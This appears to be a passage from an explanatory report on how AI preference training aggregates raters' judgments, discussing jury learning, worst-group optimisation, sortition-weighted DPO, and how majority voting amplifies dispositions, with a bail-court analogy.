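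Another approach is to model each rater separately. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model uses people's past ratings and demographics to predict how each of them would rate a text. A developer chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury, and the system combines the jurors' predicted ratings into a verdict. The developer therefore has to choose explicitly whose views count, instead of leaving that hidden in the labels. When Xu and colleagues tested a version of jury learning on five datasets, it was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the toxicity of online comments.

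Newer results suggest that keeping disagreement in the data doesn't ensure that a model will reproduce it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three models for classifying hateful and offensive posts, trained on majority labels, soft labels and individual raters' labels. On disputed posts, about 70 percent of each model's predictions matched the majority. Training on individual raters' labels lowered the model's average confidence in its errors at the disputed boundary between hateful and offensive posts from 0.71 to 0.50, but didn't make it more accurate. One reason may be that the model averaged its predictions for individual raters at the end, which again favoured the majority.

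*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested similar methods on sexism in Arabic comments. Training on soft labels or individual raters' labels reliably changed how well the models matched the raters in only five of 16 comparisons. These two studies tested classifiers, whereas Ali and colleagues trained models that write answers, so the results don't contradict each other.

People with unusual views are also harder to model. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models of individual raters were better at predicting people who agreed with others, and that having more ratings from a person didn't significantly help. If that holds generally, an imaginary jury would represent its conventional members more accurately than its dissenters.

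Some methods go further and treat dissent as error. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of 227 raters and gives less weight to those with low estimates. This raised a model's win rate on an automated benchmark from 39.3 to 44.4 percent, so it probably removes some real noise. But it may also give less weight to careful raters with rare values, because their ratings can look much like those of careless raters.

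### Protecting the worst-served group

Instead of averaging everyone's preferences, a developer can try to do as well as possible for the group that the model serves worst. Suppose 70 percent of raters belong to one group and 30 percent to another, and two candidate answers have these rewards:

| Answer | Larger group | Smaller group | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
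| B | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |

Ordinary training favours A because it has the higher average. A method called MaxMin-RLHF favours B. It fits a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise whichever group's reward is lowest.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) point out in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF works poorly when the worst-served group is a minority, which is when it matters most. A small group supplies few ratings, so its reward model is inaccurate. SharedRep-RLHF learns features that all groups' ratings have in common and uses them to improve each group's reward model. It raised win rates by up to 20 percent compared with MaxMin-RLHF.

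A version for DPO solves

min over models of [max over weights w of Σ w_g × loss_g],

where loss_g measures how badly the model fits group g's choices and the weights add up to 1. During training, the weights move towards the group with the highest loss. The survey *RLHF* (2025) reports, second-hand, that this narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups by 34 percent on one benchmark.

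These methods protect only the groups that a developer defines, and they cannot correct a leaning that every group shares. That is why a related method removed so little of the planted bias in the experiment with names on AI answers. These methods can also give a small group a lot of power. If 2 percent of raters want the harshest answers and count as a separate group, a model trained for the worst-served group has to give harsher answers. Someone must therefore decide which groups deserve this protection.

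### A lottery for raters

Citizens' assemblies use sortition, or random selection with quotas, to form a small group that resembles the public. In February 2026, Sana, Wu and Wells applied sortition to AI training in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, starts from the PRISM dataset, whose raters had volunteered and did not match any country's population.

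They first set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, so that each category's share of the panel would be within 10 percent of its share of American adults. A category that made up 20 percent of adults, for example, had to fill between 18 and 22 percent of the seats. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 of the 1,394 raters.

Many panels of 145 satisfied the quotas, so an algorithm set the probabilities for a lottery among them. It maximizes the lowest chance any rater has of being selected, then the next lowest, and so on. Raters who match on all seven attributes get the same chance.

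They then trained models with DPO in two ways. The Hard Panel version draws one panel and uses only its members' choices. If L_i is the average training loss on rater i's choices, it minimises

(1/145) × Σ L_i, summed over the panel.

Using each person's average gives everyone an equal say, however many comparisons they made. The Soft Panel version keeps all the raters but weights each by π_i, the chance of being drawn:

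(1/145) × Σ π_i × L_i, summed over all raters.

A rater who would be on half of all panels counts ten times as much as one who would be on a twentieth of them. Because rater i appears in a share π_i of panels, the Soft Panel loss equals the average Hard Panel loss over the lottery.

To test the models, the researchers used 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had helped to write. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the Hard Panel version won 61.8 percent of comparisons against the version trained on all raters equally, and the Soft Panel version won 52.0 percent against that same version. The model that came second overall was trained on a subset of 230 raters that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the United States. The order was the same for two smaller models.

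These results are weaker evidence for demographic balance than they look. The Hard and Soft Panels have the same loss on average, so balance alone can't explain why the Hard Panel did so much better. It may have been a lucky draw, since Sana and colleagues trained on only one panel. The amount of data may matter too. All the models received the same number of training updates, so the Hard Panel model was trained on each comparison about 20 times, the representative subset's model about 12 times and the others twice. The models rank in the same order. Shorter training for the two smaller datasets didn't change the ranking, but it still covered each comparison about 12 and 7 times. Training on 145 raters drawn without quotas would help settle the question, but Sana and colleagues don't report that comparison.

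The Soft Panel avoids this problem because it uses the same comparisons as the full dataset. Its advantage was only two percentage points, and some of that may come from giving each rater's choices equal weight before applying the lottery weights, which the full-dataset version did not do.

### Whether demographic balance balances dispositions

The seven quotas did not include ideology or punitiveness, and the tests did not measure whether the panel changed how harsh the model was. Sana and colleagues themselves call quotas "imperfect proxies for values". Saakyan and colleagues found that demographics explain little of the variation in raters' severity, which supports that view.

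Suppose 30 percent of the public is punitive, but punitive people are less likely to volunteer to rate chatbots and make up only 15 percent of volunteers in every demographic group. A panel drawn from these volunteers will still be about 15 percent punitive, even if it meets all the demographic quotas. In a true random sample of 145 members of the public, the share would usually fall between 22 and 38 percent. Random selection can balance traits that nobody has thought to measure, but only if the people selected agree to take part. In PRISM, the lottery came after people had volunteered. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were recorded as being in the United States.

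A developer could add a quota for ideology, or for harshness on a set of realistic cases. But each quota makes a suitable panel harder to find, and seven quotas already limited this panel to about a tenth of the raters. Someone would also have to decide which population the panel should match.

### Whether combining fixes the majority's disposition in place

Combining judgments protects people from unusual overseers, but it also reduces the influence of overseers in the minority. Suppose 60 percent of overseers would detain a borderline defendant. A single overseer would detain him 60 percent of the time, a random panel of three deciding by majority vote 65 percent, a panel of 11 about 75 percent and a panel of 101 about 98 percent. Training on ratings can amplify a modest majority in a similar way. If the 60 percent are too punitive, combining judgments makes their mistake more frequent.

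One reply is that the minority doesn't have much influence when individuals decide either. Its view prevails only when a defendant happens to be assigned to one of its members, and panels reduce that inconsistency. An organisation can also change the voting rule. If a panel of three must be unanimous to detain, it detains this defendant about 22 percent of the time. The rule then works like a decision threshold, and the organisation has to choose it openly.

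*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) proposes keeping a record of dissent. Courts issue binding rulings by majority vote but publish dissenting opinions, which later judges can use. Developers could likewise release each rater's choices instead of only the combined label. Others could then combine those choices under a different rule, or see that raters had chosen the label "harmful" by three votes to two.

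Recording how close a vote was doesn't help the people the current decision affects. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target. A chatbot can sometimes avoid this by presenting more than one view. A bail court has to either release or detain the defendant, so it can only record how close the vote was and perhaps send close cases for a second hearing.

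None of these replies addresses a disposition that nearly everyone on the panel shares, because there would be little dissent to protect or record. An outside standard can sometimes reveal such a disposition, as when Virginia's risk scores showed that judges were generally lenient towards young defendants.
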